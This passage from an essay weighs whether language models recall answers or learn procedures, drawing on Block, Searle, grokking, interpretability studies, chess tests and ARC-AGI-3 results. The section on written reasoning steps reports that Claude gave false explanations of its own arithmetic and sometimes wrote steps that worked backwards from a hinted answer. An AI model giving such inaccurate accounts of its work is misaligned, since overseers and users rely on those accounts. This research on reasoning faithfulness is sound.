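The best case for premise 2 comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses without thinking. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour, and the machine stores those in which the second party's replies make sense. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and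 types the next sentence, and so on. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

This machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it in. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own intelligence.

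Block writes that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibited would be its own. His argument therefore supports premise 2 only in the narrow sense, where retrieval means returning an answer that somebody has already worked out. This covers a model that recites a textbook proof, but not one that works out a new sum by carrying digits, because nobody put that answer in.

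*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees with him that the machine is unintelligent but disputes his explanation. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows what it lacks, so we can deny it intelligence without looking at its inner workings.

### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, is

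50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) allowed far more storage than one bit per atom. He assumed one bit for every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. On his figures, a store the size of the universe would hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, still far short of 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, so the table may need to cover only plausible English, which Shieber's calculation allows for. He estimates that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of plausible texts by 32. By this count there are about 10¹¹³ plausible texts of 75 words, and the table outgrows his universe-sized store at about 122 words, or 37 seconds of speech. Signals also take time to travel to and from such a large store, which reduces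 the limit to about 27 seconds. At a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile could hold a table covering less than six seconds of speech.

Block anticipated this kind of objection and estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he wanted to show that intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour alone. Shieber's calculation does not refute that, but it matters to anyone judging a real machine. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) points out that a memorising machine could last only a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all".

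A system that answers well whatever the input must therefore compress, using the same stored structure for a great many inputs, as the 200-row addition table does. An LLM that can hold an open-ended conversation is not a table of whole answers, but it could still work in many other ways, some of them shallow.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It had a reply to every possible input and stored very little, but people who set out to test it were rarely fooled for long. Block suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people in a long test, since people also get bored and stop paying attention. The counting argument works only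 when the answers are good and nobody could have predicted the questions, because a model can do well on a fixed exam by having seen it before.

Block did not think compression was enough for intelligence either. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's responses by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It could run for years without needing more memory. He thought that when the person did philosophy, the computer would only be calculating trajectories to mimic someone doing philosophy. This conclusion seems much less obvious than his verdict on the table, because no programmer thought of the replies beforehand. It depends on a different idea, that simulating an activity is not the same as doing it.

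### Searle's room and the simulated storm

John Searle gave the best-known argument for that idea in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him, by shape alone, which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

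This claim is much broader than the recall argument. It covers rules of any sophistication, and Searle applies the same reasoning to a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, a network that had learned genuine procedures would understand no more than one that had memorised its answers. His argument therefore does not support premise 1.

A common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in The New York Review of Books that this phrase ridicules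 the reply.

The phrase also understates the scale. To produce one token by hand from a model with 8 billion weights, the man would have to do about 8 billion multiplications, which would take some 250 years at one per second. Our intuitions about a man shuffling papers may not be reliable for a process that large, although its size alone does not show that it involves understanding.

Searle's answer about memorising the rules proves less than he thinks. If the symbols encoded chess positions and the man's replies beat every opponent, the moves would be good chess even if he didn't know he was playing a game. His ignorance wouldn't show that the system lacked the skill. The two sides disagree about whether a system could also understand Chinese when the man does not, and I doubt that the thought experiment can settle that.

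Searle also argues that a simulation of understanding wouldn't understand anything, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm wouldn't leave us drenched. The usual reply is that simulated arithmetic is arithmetic. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 plus 2, and a shopkeeper can use that answer. The simulated storm can't wet anyone because it has no water, but a calculation needs only the right relation between input and output. The same is true of computer programs and proofs, since a proof can be valid whether it came from a mathematician, a simulation of one or a lucky guess.

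Searle could accept all of this about the output. He denies that a computer has any idea that its "4" means 4, but he grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophers' term for the way a belief or a wish is about something. He assumes a program whose answers match a native speaker's, so his conclusion cannot limit how good a program's answers could be.

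### Ability and understanding

People who deny that LLMs understand may be making either of two claims. Searle's is about inner states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how his focus shifted from understanding to consciousness and intentionality. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's claim is about something one can test. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she says the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She thought in 2024 that LLMs lacked this. Later models could perform well enough to prove her wrong about them, but no level of performance could prove Searle wrong.

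Whether a model understands in Mitchell's sense bears directly on AGI. OpenAI's charter, ARC Prize's definition and Hassabis's Einstein test are all based on what a system does, so a system could satisfy all three while philosophers still disagreed about whether it was conscious. If the human cognitive abilities that Hassabis requires were taken to include understanding in Searle's sense, no test of performance, including the Einstein test, could establish AGI.

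A singularity depends even less on inner states. If AI systems could design better AI systems, the new designs would work whether or not the designers were conscious. Consciousness may still matter greatly for how people should treat such systems.

The argument about meaning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* raises the same issue. Training on text alone may leave a model without meanings. If this causes mistakes when the model encounters something new, it limits what the model can do, and experiments can detect that limit. Otherwise, it doesn't prevent AGI as OpenAI or ARC Prize defines it, or a singularity.

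## Do models store answers or learn procedures?

Researchers investigate whether a network has memorised sums or learned to add by tracing the computation inside it, changing part of it and checking how the answer is affected. They have done this most completely for tiny networks that do a single kind of arithmetic.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. The models received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

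In one experiment, researchers trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, then reached nearly 100% accuracy by about a million. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

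On some tables, the network only memorised the examples it had seen. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed to generalise in the time allowed even when trained on 95% of the table. The delay before generalising also depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned after training to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

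*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71. The ordinary sum is 126, which becomes 13 after wrapping around at 113. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. The two angles add up to 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the position of 13.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It combines two angles with a rule from school trigonometry,

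cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching rule for sines, where w is the angle between one number and the next. It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only the circle above, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network gets around this by using five circles with different spacings, w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

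This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them. This would be hard to explain if the circles were just a convenient description of a table of stored answers.

They also followed the two kinds of solution through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network relied on memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular procedure developed alongside them, so the same weights held both a store of answers and a general method, but accuracy on new sums stayed low. Training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Because the memorised answers needed larger weights than the procedure, weight decay eventually removed them, and accuracy on new sums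 rose sharply.

The method a network learns depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) concludes that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

These experiments show that gradient descent can turn a network that memorises answers into one that calculates them. But the network was trained on nearly a third of all possible problems in its small domain, and a language model's training data never covers that large a share of the problems it could be given.

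### Inside a commercial model

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode one layer, and commercial models are far larger. Their individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", each of which is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

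For a given prompt, the team graphed how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and affect the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended partly on the intermediate step and was not just a memorised phrase. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed this step.

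The model adds 36 and 59 in two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, apparently using a memorised table of single-digit sums. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute an observation would end, given that the observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently reuses the same piece of arithmetic in different contexts, which a store of solved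 sums would not do.

The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote one that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare a word well in advance and build a sentence towards it. However, the researchers found features for an upcoming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined.

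Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The imitation network leaves part of the computation unexplained, and the method does not explain why attention goes where it does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in this model, but not how often it uses them.

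### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favorable conclusion about four open models. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and looked for the most important neurons, each of which is one of the key-value memories that Geva and colleagues described. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of its performance.

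Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers below 165. Only 158 would get a boost from all three. Enough of these rules together can pick out an answer that none of them could find alone.

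The team matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They also tracked the rules through the training of another of the models, Pythia-6.9B. The rules appeared early and accumulated, and no grokking-like change replaced them with an exact method.

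The models cannot be storing each sum in its own neuron. There are about 500,000 sums in which both numbers and the result are at most 1,000, and Llama3-8B had only 3,200 neurons that were important for addition. But Llama3-8B doesn't have a reliable procedure either, because it gets some problems wrong. When it failed, it had plenty of relevant rules, but together they boosted the right answer too little. This resembles the "superficial approximation" of arithmetic that Chiang saw in GPT-3.

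These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes working digit by digit difficult. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku also differs from these models less than it first appears, because its two paths are rules of thumb too. The circular method in the small network is exact and covers every case. The methods researchers have found in large models are less complete, but they still work on sums the models never stored.

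### Orbits without gravity

A network can also learn a method that works without learning why it works. Similarly, in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and used this to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applies to things other than planets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted a planet's next position almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on the planet, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system. If the network already represented forces in some form, these few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest well, but its predictions were poor.

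In a larger test, the team searched for formulas that fitted the forces the network predicted in five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

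The same team examined networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. About 90% of the networks' top choices were legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The network seems to have tracked little beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, which the network initially treated as unrelated symbols. It learned only roughly which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and without accurate distances it could not work out the force. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned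 to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

A transformer can therefore infer forces from orbits, but researchers who already knew the answer chose the restrictions that led it there. They argue that these restrictions are general and not specific to gravity. Even the ellipse-fitting network did more than recall particular orbits, but its excellent predictions didn't guarantee that it had learned anything it could use for a different question. Both experiments used networks trained only on orbits, so they don't settle what an LLM learns from text that includes physics textbooks.

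### Do the written steps do any work?

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that people should not read the steps a reasoning model writes out as a record of its reasoning. Training typically rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing directly pushes the steps to be correct or meaningful. If that is right, the steps are not a reliable way to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or following a procedure. The paper accepts that writing the steps improves performance.

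Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the "aha moment" that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its R1 model. The model would write "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. They object that this only adds one more token to the context for the next step. But writing down a carried 1 in a long sum also only adds a token, and that token is useful. The objection shows that "aha" need not mean what it would mean from a person, but it doesn't settle whether writing "aha" affects what follows.

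Experiments provide better evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several:

- In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer.
- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.
- In 2025, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley studied open reasoning models and found that 30% to 60% of their steps had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

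The first result is the strongest evidence against the idea that the steps help because of their meaning. The dots are more ambiguous, because they contain no words but each extra token still gives the model more room to calculate. The third result implies that a large share of the steps did matter. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, accepts that the steps help and may play a part in the model's internal computation, and warns users only against relying on what they appear to mean.

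Anthropic's circuit studies suggest that the answer varies by problem. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active, matching its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When it had a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

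When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude also gave a false explanation, saying that it carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Claude still used a procedure to get the answer, so unfaithful explanations are not evidence that a model is only recalling answers.

Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models could collapse completely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this was due to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He may be right, but his explanation concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the written steps are faithful. He also pointed to the published reasoning behind an OpenAI model's solution of a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, but that was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with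 the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw steps of their reasoning models private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat these experiments on the best models.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the steps help a model retrieve, much as a person might mumble a few related words to jog their memory. This doesn't settle what the model retrieves.

### Which documents does an answer depend on?

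In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

The influence of a document is roughly how much more probable the answer would become if the document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so the team estimated it:

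influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss on document x, and θ stands for the weights. The gradients, marked ∇, describe how f and L respond to small changes in the weights. H measures the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, the team found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times in pieces spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, a search turned up documents in the training data with the result of an intermediate step, but they were not among the most influential.

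The documents that did matter often worked through similar problems with other numbers. For 20 problems that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes in 16 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others. Most factual questions, by contrast, depended on separate sets of documents.

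The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to depend on rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their study is also limited to easy mathematics and doesn't cover training after pretraining.

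Later work has instead studied the question by changing what models train on. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on the output of simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, which vary with the type of algorithm. This supports the idea that models can carry procedures from one task to another. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. Influence scores are therefore mainly useful for explaining what a model has already learned.

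On this evidence, the same model can store answers to some questions and apply procedures to others. Cohere's larger model correctly gave the year the Beinecke Library opened, which it must have stored, but it seems to have learned a method for calculating slopes that works with any numbers. Simple addition combines the two, using small memorised tables and rough rules inside a larger calculation. In the narrow sense, premise 1 is therefore true of only some answers, and a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model stored it or worked it out.

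## How do models do on problems unlike anything they have seen?

Researchers can test whether a model recalls answers or works them out by giving it problems it is less and less likely to have seen. If it only recalled answers, its performance would fall to the level of guessing once it had no relevant answers stored. A model that followed a correct procedure would do as well as before, provided the new problems were no harder.

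That condition is difficult to meet because unusual problems are often harder, for people as well as machines. The chess master in Chase and Simon's study lost his advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Outsiders also rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Researchers have therefore disguised well-known problems, or invented new ones and kept them private.

### Disguised and altered problems

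In 2023, Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on a classic planning exercise in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged, it solved only a few per cent. Ordinary planning software works equally well whatever the actions are called, so this was good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording.

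The group repeated the test in 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. Still, a system that only matched familiar wording could not have solved half of the disguised problems. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names lowered its score too, but by less than it had for older models.

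*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates to vary their names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions, and GPT-4o did about the same. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, many models subtracted the five. If the models were recalling solved problems, new numbers should have caused more trouble than an irrelevant remark. The results fit better with models that had learned the usual form of a school problem, in which every number matters.

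Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported the collapse in accuracy that Bubeck attributed to a quirk of obsolete models. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small stacks and failed completely on large ones, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

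Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a 15-disc tower takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. When he asked models to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they succeeded. Lack of room doesn't explain every failure, since models also failed with ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar exercises in programming, so a model that worked by recall ought to find it easy. The study is evidence that those models made mistakes in long sequences, and it has little bearing on unfamiliar problems.

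None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. For newer models, the best evidence comes from chess and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied familiarity without needing to see the training data. Chess has about 10⁴³ possible positions, and people have studied only a tiny fraction of them, mostly from the start of the game. The team assembled 500 positions of each of three kinds:

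- Familiar positions, each of which occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Related positions, which arise after ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- Random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move without using tools. Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, then calculated how much the move lost compared with its own choice, in hundredths of a pawn. A loss under 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. The team capped losses at 1,000 and counted every illegal move as 1,000.

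The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT rows use the notation that names the start and end squares, and the other rows use standard chess notation.

| Model | Familiar | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
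| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. In random positions, the legal moves made by GPT models that used little or no reasoning were no better than legal moves picked at random.

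The illegal moves are more informative, as Pleiss and colleagues argue, because the rules are the same on every board. Someone who knows how a knight moves may play badly in a strange position but will still move the knight correctly. Marcus raised the same problem when GPT-5 came out, citing tests by Mathieu Acher in which the model still struggled to follow the rules of chess.

Newer models also improved most where they were already good. The average loss in familiar positions fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by about 70% again from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In random positions, it fell by 9% and then by 6%. Premise 3 of the recall argument predicts this pattern.

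GPT-5 did better when it had time to reason. At the moderate setting, it made no illegal moves in the 500 related positions, and its average loss there fell by about 85%. It is unlikely to have recalled those moves, since the positions came from random play and were missing from the database.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model to use what it has memorised. They calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved play by 22.5% in familiar positions, 7.2% in related ones and 3.8% in random ones. But these figures are the total improvement divided by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. The total improvement was 77% in familiar positions, 85% in related ones and 65% in random ones. The lower rate in random positions doesn't by itself show that the model relies on memory, because a person who thinks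 longer about harder positions would also improve less per minute.

The random positions are probably harder. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. In one example, GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, although their king was in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions with a check and under 1% of those without. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network learned by playing against itself, also did much worse in some kinds of position than in others, with an average loss of about 4 in its best kind and 54 in its worst.

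Some of the scores would have been better under other settings. To compare models from different companies, the team ran each one at its lowest reasoning setting. It also limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 40% of its answers on random boards. Excluding those answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves on random boards from 72% to 54%.

No people took the test, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite a study in which experts and novices spotted checks with error rates below 1%, even when letters replaced the usual chess symbols. That supports their view that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions, though the task was much simpler.

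The newest GPT and Claude models in the study are GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Only GPT-5 was also run at a higher reasoning setting. The study is therefore strong evidence that models depend on familiar patterns when they answer without reasoning first, but much weaker evidence about models that do reason first, which is how people use them for hard problems.

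### Games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper turns his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring skills, into a formula. In simplified form, a system that masters a task scores

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is a weighted average of such scores over many tasks. Priors are what the system knew beforehand, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what it has already met. Recalling a stored solution therefore scores nothing.

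The first test he built on this idea, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Then o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. The best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are now 98.5% on this test and 95.8% on a harder second version.

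In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation attributes the long wait to the limits of memorisation. It argues that models that answer without extended reasoning can only interpolate between patterns from training. These models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The foundation accepts that reasoning models can adapt somewhat to new tasks, but only in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and where training could supply exact feedback.

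This is a more sophisticated version of the recall argument, in which models store ways of reasoning about particular subjects. The Foundation says human reasoning differs because domain knowledge does not limit it. That seems too generous to people, given how much the chess master's skill depended on familiar positions.

The Foundation also suspects that models had been trained on puzzles like its own. While working on the second version, Gemini 3 labelled the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are the usual ARC colour codes, but the prompt had not mentioned them. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these puzzles, little about a new one would be unfamiliar to the model.

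The third version is meant to make such practice less useful. It has 135 small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Each turn, the model sees the grid and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a square. The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but the model isn't told the rules or what counts as winning.

To limit the prior knowledge players need, the games use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use largely different mechanics.

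Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

A model's score for a level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%. One that needs 50 scores 4%, and the run stops there. Later levels count for more.

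### From under 1% to 100%

The leading models made very little progress in the games. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model would score about 0.3% if it cleared only the first of five levels in every game and needed five times as many actions as people.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how those two models failed, based on 160 replays. Both kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that only made sense in the old games. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a mistaken idea of what a click did, kept that idea in the second level, and never recovered. This is some of the most direct evidence for the recall argument, although it relies partly on the models' own written reasoning.

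Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) covers the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December and states which harness was used for several of the autumn scores. ARC Prize has two harnesses, a simpler one called the standard harness and one called the provider adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
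|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table does not label scores by harness. The best standard score in December was Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so its 97.7% and the 99.1% listed for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon must both come from the adapter.

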